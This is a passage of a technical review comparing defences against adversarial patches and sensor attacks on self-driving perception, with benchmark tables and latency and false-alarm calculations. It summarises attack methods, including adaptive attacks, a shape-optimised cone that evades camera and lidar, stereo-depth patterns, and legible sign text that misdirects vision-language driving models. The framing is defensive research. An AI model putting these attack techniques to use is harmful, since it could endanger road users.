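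Nine of the defences locate the patch and mask it, and the other two are certified. For each of the nine masking defences, the table shows the average precision for detecting people, averaged over the 11 detectors. The attacks in the table are static hiding attacks. The clean scores come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | What it looks for | Under attack | No attack | Time per image |
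|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74% | 92.70% | – |
| SAC | learned patch pixels | 60.88% | 92.70% | 0.044 s |
| Adyolo | learned "patch" objects | 63.12% | 92.69% | 0.062 s |
| NutNet | areas that an autoencoder copies badly | 76.53% | 89.41% | 0.071 s |
| Zmask | unusually strong network activity | 56.71% | 90.99% | 0.417 s |
| NAPGuard | learned "patch" objects | 75.94% | 92.68% | 0.459 s |
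| LGS | sharp changes between pixels | 71.58% | 86.64% | 0.832 s |
| Jedi | unusually varied pixel values | 58.85% | 87.86% | 3.4 s |
| DIFFender | areas that a diffusion model finds unusual | 56.23% | 86.55% | 12.2 s |
| PAD | regions unlike their surroundings | 76.12% | 91.41% | 32.1 s |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard protect almost equally well, but a car would travel 2 m while NutNet processed a frame and almost 900 m while PAD did. Like MagNet, NutNet uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but it measures the error on small blocks of the image and masks the blocks where it is high instead of rejecting the whole image.

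The averages hide cases where a defence made detection worse. Under attack, the detector YOLOv7 scored 65.14% with no defence, 63.66% with NutNet and 56.53% with DIFFender. These attacks did relatively little damage to YOLOv7, so masking parts of the scene could easily do more harm than the patch. The DIFFender results need particular caution because Zheng and colleagues had to reconstruct some of its code.

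Liu and colleagues' table is a better guide to how one-step and layered defences compare than the benchmark, which does not make that comparison. LGS was originally a one-step filter, but Zheng and colleagues replaced its smoothing with masking because many modern patches are already smooth. The running times depend heavily on the implementation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LGS was faster than SAC, and PAD took about 4 to 6 seconds.

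The supplement also compares black, grey and inpainted fillings. The choice made little difference overall, though black did better than grey, and inpainting helped some defences and harmed others. Inpainting takes 30% of APEX's running time, so it may not be worth the delay if the only aim is to restore detection.

**Locating a patch accurately is not enough.** Some earlier studies judged defences by how closely their masks matched the patches. NAPGuard was clearly the best by this measure, but NutNet allowed the fewest attacks to succeed, even though its masks were only average. On one type of naturalistic patch, NAPGuard's masks had an overlap score of 35%, compared with 13% for NutNet, but NAPGuard raised detection of people by only 2.8 points, while NutNet raised it by 10.1.

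Masks get the same kind of overlap score as boxes, the shared area divided by the total area covered. This score does not distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. If a patch has 1,000 pixels, a mask that covers 700 of them and nothing else scores 70%, but leaves 300 pixels that may still fool the detector. A mask that covers the whole patch and 3,000 pixels of wall scores only 25%, but removes the attack completely. If those 3,000 pixels were the person's body instead of wall, the score would be the same, but the detector would miss the person.

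Patch size has a similar effect. The defences found large patches more easily but restored fewer detections, probably because a large patch leaves less of the person visible after removal.

Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring the average precision for the attacked object instead. This is sensible, although their finding that this measure agrees well with defence performance is almost true by definition.

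**Unfamiliar patches.** Most defences barely improved detection when people wore naturalistic patches. Zheng and colleagues found that these patches differ little in fine detail from noisier ones, and concluded that the defences struggle because naturalistic patches are unlike those used to train them. But naturalistic patches were also much weaker attacks, which left less for a defence to restore. Without a defence, detectors scored 71% to 73% against the two naturalistic types and 34% to 44% against three others.

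Retraining supports the explanation based on training data. With the original SAC, detectors scored 4.17% against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch designed for clothing. After SAC was retrained on the benchmark's other patches, they scored 71.29%. Across three retrained defences, the average gain was 15.09 points. The gain was about 29 points for the two types of patch left out of the training data and 10 points for the others, against which the original defences had done better.

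**Patches that imitate people.** Some attacks use patches to make a detector report a person who is not there. PAD and NutNet stopped these attacks completely on the six detectors tested. With the detector SSD, however, several defences made the attack more effective. The score for detecting nonexistent people, which should be zero, was 2.99% without a defence, 7.01% with SAC and 12.58% with DIFFender.

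**Adaptive attacks.** Zheng and colleagues confirmed the suspicion about SAC's one-point loss when they repeated the adaptive attack from Liu and colleagues' paper on their own patches and easily bypassed SAC. Their adaptive attacks also bypassed NutNet and LGS. PAD was the most robust defence, and DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi were relatively robust. Zmask detects patches by their strong network activity and Jedi by their varied pixels, and patches that avoid these signs tend to be weaker attacks.

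PAD's result may owe more to a weak attack than to a strong defence. Zheng and colleagues could not compute useful gradients through SAM, which PAD uses, so they instead made the patch resemble its surroundings. Yang and colleagues attacked PAD with BPDA, an adaptive attack that uses substitute gradients, though on a different task, classifying 3D objects. It succeeded 90.47% of the time, compared with 25% to 29% for three static white-box attacks. Against SAC, the success rate rose from about 10% under static attacks to 57.01% under the adaptive one. Against DIFFender, the adaptive attack succeeded 45.08% of the time and one of the static attacks 61.40%, so the adaptive attack on DIFFender was probably weak.

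### Certified designs

A certificate against patches has to hold whatever the patch contains. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) achieves this for image classifiers by masking twice. It requires a maximum patch size and uses it to prepare a set of masks, at least one of which will cover the patch wherever it is.

1. It classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
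2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the label never changes, it outputs that minority label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

The guarantee applies to any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when there is no attack. Suppose someone adds a patch to a certified picture of a stop sign, and the classifier outputs "speed limit" under most masks that miss the patch. At least one mask covers the patch, and under that mask the classifier outputs "stop sign". Adding any second mask then gives the same image as putting both masks on the clean picture. The classifier is known to label that image correctly, so the label stays "stop sign" and passes the test.

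If the wrong label is in the minority, it fails the test because one of the second masks covers the patch and the label changes to "stop sign". The wrong label also cannot be unanimous in the first round, so the output is correct in every case.

On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reports 83.9% clean accuracy and a guarantee for 62.1% of pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The certificate requires a clean, correctly labelled picture, so it measures the protected share of a test set, and a car cannot use it to check whether the current frame is safe. The method is also slow. A set of 36 masks allows 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself, which matches the maximum number of runs for the masking defence that Saxena and colleagues studied.

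Object detection is harder to certify because one picture can contain many objects. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, compare an ordinary detector with a robust classifier that estimates only whether there is some object at each position. The classifier examines small areas separately, which limits how many of its results one patch can affect. If the patch is p pixels wide, each area is r pixels wide, and neighbouring areas are s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

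⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

areas in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel areas and a spacing of 8, that is 8 in each direction, or 64 areas in total. The classifier then combines the results in a way that limits the influence of any few of them, for example by clipping extreme values or taking a majority vote.

| Ordinary detector | Robust classifier | Result |
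|---|---|---|
| finds an object | finds an object | output the detector's box |
| finds an object | finds nothing | output the detector's box |
| finds nothing | finds an object | raise an alarm |

DetectorGuard, in the second row, performs less than 1% worse than the ordinary detector on clean images, even though certified classifiers lose more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. It avoids that loss by keeping any object that the detector reports, even if its classifier misses it. But the same rule lets through a patch that makes the detector report a nonexistent object, so the guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects.

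For each object in a test picture, Xiang and Mittal check whether any allowed patch could hide it from both models. If none could, they certify the object, and DetectorGuard will either detect it or raise an alarm. The guarantee applies to a single patch, small enough that a person could still recognise the object. The patch may be on the object, near it or far away. A box around part of the object counts as a detection.

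An alarm counts as success too, even though it does not show where the object is and an attacker might trigger it on purpose.

Zheng and colleagues tested DetectorGuard and a later certified defence, ObjectSeeker, with one static patch per scene. On the detector YOLOv3, DetectorGuard scored 68.50% and ObjectSeeker 69.16%, compared with 87.42% for NutNet and 32.20% without a defence. DetectorGuard does not repair boxes, so its gain presumably comes from how the benchmark counts alarms. The comparison also leaves out the main benefit of certification, the guaranteed lower bound.

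### Gathering more views before deciding

All these defences work on a single image, whereas REIN-EAD, by Yang and colleagues, moves the camera to get more views. A perception network combines each new view with a memory of the earlier ones, and a second network uses that memory to choose the next camera movement. Yang and colleagues trained the second network by trial and error, rewarding movements that reduced both the error and the uncertainty of the prediction over the whole sequence. For face recognition, a sequence has up to 16 steps.

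In the tests on faces, extra views were not enough on their own. The strongest static attack, which used patches designed to work from many angles, succeeded 76.77% of the time when the camera moved at random and the system combined the views without the trained memory. The success rate was 30.77% with the trained memory and 7.37% with the full system. Yang and colleagues restricted the camera's angles so that REIN-EAD could not simply turn until the patch was out of sight.

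Adaptive attacks on faces did only slightly better than static ones, with highest success rates of 14.43% and 13.54% respectively. In the more informative test, on 3D objects, an adaptive attack succeeded 28.96% of the time, compared with at most 4.34% for static attacks. That rate is much lower than the 57.01% for SAC, but the defence still falls well short of the 95% reduction in attack success that Yang and colleagues claim. The camera could turn up to 90 degrees to either side of the object, so some of the protection may come from views in which the patch is hard to see.

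The driving test used 41 vehicles in CARLA, with a patch on the side of each. The table gives average precision over several overlap thresholds. The first attack optimises a patch over many viewpoints, and the second produces camouflage that blends into the surroundings. In this test, SAC had been trained on attacked images.

| Defence | No attack | Many-viewpoint patch | Camouflage patch |
|---|---|---|---|
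| None | 80.97% | 28.47% | 38.87% |
| LGS | 80.32% | 74.73% | 51.34% |
| SAC | 79.28% | 31.68% | 39.09% |
| REIN-EAD | 83.15% | 82.82% | 82.86% |

REIN-EAD almost eliminated the effect of both patches, and it was the only one of these defences that coped with camouflage. However, the comparison favours it because the other defences had only one view of each vehicle. The attacks were also static.

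Yang and colleagues report that REIN-EAD needs less computing time than LGS or SAC, and that choosing the camera movements takes only 1.6% of that time. On a road, collecting the views would cause a larger delay. At OpenPilot's 20 frames a second, collecting 16 views takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 22 m. A car also cannot move its camera freely around another vehicle. It gets new angles mainly from its own motion, and the view hardly changes when it follows another car in the same lane.

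## Checking the camera against other tasks, other sensors and time

REIN-EAD gathers more evidence by moving its camera. A car can also compare the outputs of several models on the same frame, track an object across frames, or use lidar and radar. These checks are meant to fail more independently of the camera model than another filter or purifier would. Whether they do depends on how separate their evidence is. Some still rely entirely on the attacked camera image, and some physical objects can fool two kinds of sensor at once.

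### Comparing two models on one picture

Driving software often runs several vision models on each frame. An object detector draws boxes around objects, and an instance segmentation model outlines each object pixel by pixel. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, flag a frame as attacked when the two disagree too much. Two results match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap by more than a set amount, such as 50%. If the detector reports n₁ objects, the segmentation model reports n₂, and m of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of m/n₁ and m/n₂, which simplifies to

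C = 2m / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and seven match. The score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, only two of which match, the score drops to 4/48, or 0.08.

Cong Chen and colleagues attacked each of 11 models on 1,000 road pictures, using 40 PGD steps and a budget of 16/255. They tested 30 pairs of models. Their main measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture gets a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was 99.9% for the best pairs, above 95% for most and above 85% for all. In a separate comparison, one of the best pairs flagged 99.9% of attacked pictures, but the paper doesn't report the threshold or the false alarm rate for that result.

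The models in the best pairs had similar designs, so an attack on one usually damaged the other. An attack on one detector cut its mAP from 30.2% to 0.18%, and the same images cut a related segmentation model's mAP from 19.8% to 1.5%. A consistency check can still work when both models fail, as long as their errors differ. It worked here because the detector falsely detected far more riders and motorcycles than the segmentation model did.

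Comparing two models' outputs exposes an attack more easily when it wrecks the whole output, as the tested attacks did. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attacker hides one stop sign from the detector only. Nine objects still match, so the agreement score is 18/19, or about 0.95. One of the tested pairs averaged 0.91 on clean pictures, so a threshold for the whole picture would miss this attack. If the attacker hides the sign from both models, they still agree perfectly. Scoring each object separately would catch the first attack but not the second.

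The team also printed a stop sign designed to fool the detector and drove towards it. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 m, but the segmentation model found it, and the system logged an alarm. A single missing sign lowers the score a lot when few other objects are in view.

For the adaptive test, the attacker maximised a combined objective,

β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

in which L_det and L_seg measure the errors of each model and L_con measures how similar their outputs are. A higher β puts more weight on agreement. The table gives the results.

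| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| Both models | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| Both, rewarding agreement | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

Even with β at 0.995, the AUC was 0.95. That is a good result against this attack, but the AUC fell as β rose, and the researchers acknowledge that a better objective might lower it further. The attack compared the models' raw proposals, before duplicate boxes were removed, instead of the score that the defence uses. The clean mAP figures match those of a pair with different backbones (the networks that extract features from the picture), so the attack doesn't seem to have been tested on the 99.9% pairs.

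Smaller changes are also harder to detect. A perturbation budget of 4/255 still cut one detector's mAP from 30.2% to 18.7%, but it left the two models more consistent with each other than a larger budget did.

The two models together process 20 frames a second, which is encouraging because it matches the rate of OpenPilot's camera. A car that already runs both models only needs to add the comparison. But the check doesn't show which model is right, so something else has to determine how to respond to an alarm.

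### Checking labels against size and behaviour

An adversarial patch may make a model label a car as a pedestrian, but it doesn't change the car's size or how it moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, introduces PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's label fits its movement over time. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) use more kinds of evidence and also try to restore the correct label.

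PhySense first estimates a three-dimensional box for every object in the camera frames. It then considers four things:

- **Size:** how common these dimensions are for each class in existing datasets.
- **Texture:** patterns of light and dark in eight small, randomly chosen areas of the object.
- **Behaviour:** actions such as turning left, which a network recognises from the object's recent position, speed and acceleration.
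- **Interactions:** relationships between objects, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

PhySense picks the labels for all the objects in a scene together, looking for the combination with the highest total

E = Σₖ [ Σ_f p(yₖ | f) + Σ_b p_b(k) · w₁(yₖ) ] + Σ_(k,j) w₂(yₖ, yⱼ)

Here yₖ is the label of object k. The first inner sum adds the evidence from size and texture, and the second adds the probabilities of behaviours typical of that label. The final sum covers pairs of interacting objects. The weights w₁ and w₂ are learned, because some clues are more useful for some classes than for others. If the result differs from the perception model's label, PhySense reports an attack and supplies its own label. If the two agreed in earlier frames, PhySense reuses the label to save time.

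Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two public driving datasets and on video from the CARLA simulator. Each test case was a short sequence following one object.

| Dataset | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 99.7–100% | 98.2–98.3% | 4.8–5.1% |
| KITTI | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| CARLA | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1–5.2% |

Most of the mistakes were confusions between cars and trucks, which a driving system would usually treat in much the same way. The paper's miss rate of 5.4% to 5.6% on nuScenes is hard to reconcile with the table, because a detection rate of at least 99.65% implies a miss rate of at most 0.35%.

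The delay averaged 0.037 seconds on a powerful desktop computer, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about 1 m. In the simulator, this delay shifted the car's path by less than 3 cm in either direction. On the same kinds of attack, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of cases but had a false positive rate of 23.3%. DiffPure recovered only about a quarter of the correct labels, though its diffusion model had been trained on smaller images than the ones it had to clean.

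All four clues contribute. PhySense corrected 88.6% of labels without interactions, and only 70.2% without size. However, size, speed and interactions all depend on the three-dimensional boxes, which another neural network computes from the same camera frames. An attack that shifts an object's estimated distance could distort all three. This is a realistic concern, because attacks on OpenPilot had shifted the estimated distance to nearby cars by an average of 34 m.

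The adaptive attacks did not target those boxes. The first kind tried to disrupt the texture and behaviour analysis, and 12.0% of its patterns got past PhySense at least once. The second used the final outputs of PhySense and the perception model as feedback, and 7.0% of its patterns succeeded. A third, which tried to exploit the labels carried over from earlier frames, never worked. Yu and colleagues say that the second attack could do better with unlimited time. Parts of PhySense have no gradient, so they had to use a genetic algorithm, which improves patterns by trial and error. The low success rates may therefore partly reflect a slow search.

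In road tests, the researchers put printed, displayed and projected patterns on target vehicles and filmed them with a Tesla Model 3's cameras. Correction accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets because passing objects sometimes blocked the view. The displayed and projected patterns often failed to fool the perception model in daylight, so the researchers tested those in the dark or indoors.

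PhySense also needs a detected object to check, so if a patch makes the detector miss a pedestrian, there is no label to correct. The tests covered bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, but not signs. Yu and colleagues suggest that other cars slowing down could be a clue that a misread sign is a stop sign, but that clue would be missing on an empty road.

### Adding lidar or radar

Lidar measures shape and distance, so a flat sticker that fools a camera barely affects it. Many researchers therefore regard sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, as a general defence. In principle, a system could rely on any sensor that remains unaffected, but in practice it has to work out which sensor to trust.

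Many fusion models merge features from both sensors inside one network and never compare two separate answers, so they are a single step with more inputs rather than a layered defence. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* found that standard fusion methods can fail when an attacker alters one source, even if several intact sources could still give the right answer. *Fusion Is Not Enough* attacks camera-lidar models through the camera alone, because the camera is cheaper to attack.

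Camera-radar fusion has the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that moderate-strength camera attacks severely damaged both distance estimation and object detection. It attributes this to large changes in the camera features, which can dominate the merged features. Its examples include blurring the picture, which a careful attacker might avoid because it is easy to notice.

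Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, compared versions of the detector YOLOv4 that used a camera, lidar or both. The models that used both generally withstood attacks on one sensor better than the single-sensor models did. They were also more accurate on clean road scenes. The early-fusion model, which combined the sensors at its input, had an mAP of 36.1%, and the late-fusion model, which extracted features from each sensor separately before combining them, had 35.0%. The camera alone scored 32.2% and lidar alone 23.8%.

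Shaojie Wang and colleagues adversarially trained the fusion models on attacked camera pictures, then tested them with attacks on lidar. Unexpectedly, the models were much less robust to the lidar attacks than before the training. Training on lidar attacks usually made them less robust to camera attacks too, though by a smaller amount. The result matters because the survey of embodied AI by Li and colleagues counts the fragility of sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

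Part of the damage was a general loss of accuracy. Training on full-picture attacks cut the early-fusion model's clean mAP from 36.1% to 20.0% and made the model less robust to most camera attacks. The late-fusion model learned to draw boxes much larger than the cars, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training against an unrealistically strong attacker. A network trained to rely less on the camera may also rely more on lidar, so lidar errors do more harm. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

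Limiting the training attacks to the area around cars reduced the side effects. Training the late-fusion model on lidar attacks of this kind made it essentially no worse against camera attacks. Training on both sensors together also helped, but the improvement over the original models was small and did not hold for every attack. Small differences are weak evidence because there were only 202 test scenes, but the drop after full-picture training was large enough to take seriously.

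*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* reached a more favourable conclusion about adversarial training, finding that it significantly improved robustness when combined with a step that cleans up internal features. The attack used one adversarial object that could hide different vehicles from fused detectors when placed on them, mainly by corrupting the camera features. When the model projected those features into three dimensions, it could also detect distant objects that did not exist.

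### Attacking both sensors with one object

A deliberately misshapen object can affect the camera and lidar together, because its shape changes both the pixels and the laser reflections. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used such objects to attack the fusion software in Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems.

Cao and colleagues started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface. At each step, simulations calculated how the new shape would look to the camera and where the laser points would land. Both simulations had usable gradients, so one search could adjust the shape to hide it from both sensors. The lidar software groups points into cells before analysing them, which normally breaks the gradient, so they replaced that step with a smooth approximation. The finished cone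 looked slightly worn or broken.

The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time across three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes. The attacker had full knowledge of the fusion software, but objects built to attack one fusion method also worked against another about 75% of the time. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

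Physical tests give strong evidence that an object can evade lidar, but weaker evidence that it can evade lidar and a camera together. A 3D-printed object escaped detection in 107 of 108 frames from a real vehicle's lidar. The test with both sensors used a miniature scene, where the object evaded both at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. A separate radar might still trigger emergency braking, although Cao and colleagues cite a study in which emergency braking systems failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

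An attacker can also use a separate signal for each sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes making a nonexistent object appear by aiming an infrared laser at the camera and sending false laser returns to the lidar. In simulation, the attack fooled PointPillars, a lidar detector, 85.5% of the time. That figure does not measure success against a complete fusion system, where the two false signals would have to appear in the same place at the same moment. The paper argues analytically that this is possible, but leaves building the hardware to future work.

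Cao and colleagues' cone weakens the independence argument more because it needs no such timing. Adding a sensor protects best when no single physical property affects both sensors. A strange shape affects both a camera and lidar, whereas a printed patch affects only the camera.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

Two cameras provide even less independent evidence than a camera and lidar. A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in its left and right pictures and measuring how far it has shifted:

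Z = f · B / d

Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is the shift in pixels. Nearby objects shift more. Suppose f is 700 pixels and B is 0.12 m. An obstacle 12 m away then shifts by 7 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 3 and 11 pixels may fit the pictures just as well, which would put the obstacle at 28 m or 7.6 m.

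Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, show that attackers can exploit this confusion with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample and calibrate pixels, which can affect the matching. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns could make obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. They also tested another commercial camera, two traditional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar.

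In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In simulations, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. The university adds that a small pattern can be enough, and that ordinary objects such as a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

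Earlier evidence on physical patterns was less clear. Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* that repeating an optimised texture worked on digital pictures but poorly as a physical patch, so they also optimised the intervals in the pattern. Simpler patterns may have worked in the newer attack because it is based on a different analysis of the camera.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that state-of-the-art defences were ineffective. This is unsurprising for defences that look for unnatural noise, because stripes are common in ordinary scenes. Their own defence uses the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false depths. On an ordinary surface, one shift should match clearly better than the others, while on a striped surface several may score almost equally. For traditional algorithms, the University of Florida describes a software change that recognises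 repeating patterns and stops the system from choosing the wrong depth. The neural networks themselves had to be changed.

This check suits the problem better than a general attack detector. If an ordinary fence triggers an alarm, there is no attack, but the distance estimate could still be unreliable, and the alarm would be right to warn of that.

### Attacks with readable text

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process pictures and text together and can describe a scene or suggest an action in words. Signs with readable text misdirected these models in the CHAI study (2026).

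This kind of attack uses legible text and needs no hidden perturbation. The model may read the words perfectly, but it mistakenly treats them as an instruction. A purifier that preserves natural picture content will preserve the words, and a detector trained to find strange textures will have none to detect. Masking all text would remove the attack, but also speed limits, diversion notices and warnings.

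Most of the cross-checks would not help either. An object detector and a segmentation model would both detect a sign. Lidar would show a solid board, and its size and lack of movement would be normal. These layers check whether the object exists and has the right label, and this sign would pass both checks.

A more useful layer would check whether the sign has any authority and whether the proposed action is safe. It could compare the sign with a map and with the official signs for that road, and ignore commands that never appear on traffic signs. Temporary roadworks would make this difficult, because real diversions are often missing from maps. A separate collision check, using lidar or an ordinary object detector, could stop the car without reading the sign, for example if a board read "proceed" while a pedestrian was crossing. This check would not prevent a sign from sending the car down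 the wrong street if that street was empty.

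## Delay, false alarms and fallback in a moving vehicle

A car that rejects a camera frame still has to steer and brake. Suppose its camera delivers 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. A detector checks each frame and passes it to the perception model if nothing looks wrong. Otherwise, a reconstructor repairs the frame and the detector checks it again. If the repaired frame also fails, the system withholds its output, and the driving software has to rely on something else.

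In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri propose scoring defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource efficiency. These four criteria do not include the false alarm rate, which largely determines which responses to an alarm are acceptable in a car.

### False alarms per hour

The camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% flags 108 clean frames an hour, or about one every 33 seconds. Three detectors with rates of 0.5%, 1% and 1%, the limits MagNet used for colour photographs, would together flag 2,700 clean frames an hour if no two ever flagged the same frame, about 2,680 if their alarms were independent, and 1,080 if their alarms overlapped as much as possible.

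Nearly all of the detector's alarms would be false even if it caught every attack. Suppose a car processes 30 frames per second and meets one attack, lasting one second, in 1,000 hours of driving. If the detector catches every attacked frame and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, it raises 30 true alarms and 108,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 3,600 is real. The car's response to an alarm must therefore be safe to repeat thousands of times when there is no attack.

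A published "false detection rate" for a driving system may measure missed attacks rather than false alarms. *Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect attacks on a steering network. Its false detection rate counts attacked frames that pass as normal while the steering changes, so it does not show how often clean frames would trigger an alarm.

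### Waiting for several flagged frames

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only after three consecutive flagged frames. If frames were independent, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag three given clean frames in a row with a probability of one in a billion, or about once in 9,300 hours of driving.

Successive frames are far from independent. A car at 100 km/h moves less than a metre between them, so the low sun or oddly painted lorry that set off the first alarm is usually still in view. Suppose a false alarm in one frame is followed by another in the next frame 90% of the time. The 108 flagged frames an hour then arrive in about 11 bursts, averaging ten frames each. The table compares waiting rules under this assumption and under independence.

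| Flagged frames in a row before acting | False responses if frames are independent | False responses with 90% persistence | Extra distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 an hour | 10.8 an hour | 0 m |
| 3 | one in 9,300 hours | 8.7 an hour | 1.9 m |
| 15 | practically none | 2.5 an hour | 13 m |
| 60 | practically none | one in 46 hours | 55 m |

The 90% persistence rate is an assumption, and a developer would have to measure the real rate on recorded drives. Unless it is much lower, waiting for three frames prevents few false responses, and waiting long enough to prevent most of them uses up the distance in which the car should be braking.

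Waiting for three consecutive alarms also weakens the defence against real attacks. If the detector catches half of the attacked frames, independently of one another, the first run of three alarms is complete on average at the fourteenth frame, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled 12 m. If the misses cluster too, there may never be three alarms in a row. Some attacks are also very short. Bhupathiraju and colleagues triggered emergency braking by attacking a stereo camera for half a second, which is only 15 frames at this frame rate.

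### Repairing every frame or only flagged ones

If every step runs on every frame, the defence adds t_detect + t_repair each time. If the reconstructor runs only after an alarm, the average is

t_detect + p × t_repair

where p is the share of frames the detector flags. The worst case is still t_detect + t_repair, plus a second t_detect if the system checks the repaired frame.

Suppose the detector takes 5 ms and the reconstructor 200 ms, the time that *DBLP* reports for its fast purifier. Running both on every frame takes 205 ms, during which six more frames arrive. If the detector flags 2.5% of frames, repairing only those reduces the average to 10 ms, well within the 33 ms available per frame. A flagged frame still takes 205 ms, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 5.7 m. With DiffPIR, which needs 1 to 2 seconds, the average would be 30 to 55 ms, so even the average might exceed 33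 ms.

The average also conceals what happens in a burst. Ten flagged frames arrive in a third of a second but need two seconds of repair. If the system queues them, the car acts on increasingly old pictures. If it skips to the newest frame each time, it gets about five repaired frames a second instead of 30. A processor that does both jobs can keep up only while

5 + 200p ≤ 33

which means that p must stay below about 14%. Someone who can set off the detector on more than one frame in seven can overload this design without ever fooling the perception model. A second processor would keep the detector running on time, but each repair would still take 200 ms.

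### Two systems that repair after an alarm

*UNICAD*, by Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, uses a design of this kind for image classification. It compares the features of each picture with those of stored examples, called prototypes. If the similarity falls too far below its running average, a denoising autoencoder cleans the picture, and UNICAD compares it with the prototypes again. If the similarity recovers, UNICAD outputs the label and records an attack. Otherwise, it treats the object in the picture as a new kind and creates a prototype for it.

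The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, using DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, to extract the features.

| Pictures | No defence | Denoiser on every picture | Whole of UNICAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.63 | 97.24 | 92.93 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 56.8 | 90.55 | 77.77 |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.03 | 17.3 | 88.87 | 76.02 |
| C&W | 0.8 | 93.7 | 79.33 |

The denoiser alone did better than the full system in every test. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the full system that recognise new classes and make its decisions easier to interpret. That is plausible, because the full system also replaces the ordinary classifier with prototypes. With an older feature extractor, the full system's clean accuracy was 80.86%, identical to that of an earlier prototype classifier with no denoiser. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of repairing only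 flagged pictures.

The argument for UNICAD's gate is that it saves computation, but the paper gives no running times. It also describes no attack that takes the detector and denoiser into account. In a car, the rule for new classes would be risky because the system would store an attack that the denoiser cannot remove in its memory as a new kind of object.

A gated purifier for sound comes with a more useful test. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, protect models that tell genuine speech from computer-generated speech. The attacker slightly alters a fake recording so that it passes as genuine. The defence purifies each recording lightly and measures how far the model's "genuine" score falls:

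d = s(original) − s(lightly purified)

If d is above a threshold, the defence purifies the original recording again, much more strongly. Otherwise it passes on the original unchanged. The threshold is the average of d on unattacked recordings plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

To test the gate, Kayhan and Yan also ran the strong purification on every recording. The table gives the results for AASIST, one of three speech models. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the model accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, so lower is better.

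| Purification | No attack | PGD, L∞ | PGD, L2 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, on every recording | 1.90% | 20.80% | 17.60% | 9.00% |
| Strong, on every recording | 6.30% | 24.40% | 20.00% | 14.60% |
| Strong, on flagged recordings only | 2.30% | 9.30% | 10.30% | 5.20% |

Strong purification did more harm than good until the gate restricted it. Each of these tests mixes attacked fakes with unaltered genuine recordings, so part of the improvement under attack comes from better results on ordinary speech. Kayhan and Yan also chose their settings using the same recordings, which somewhat favours the gated version.

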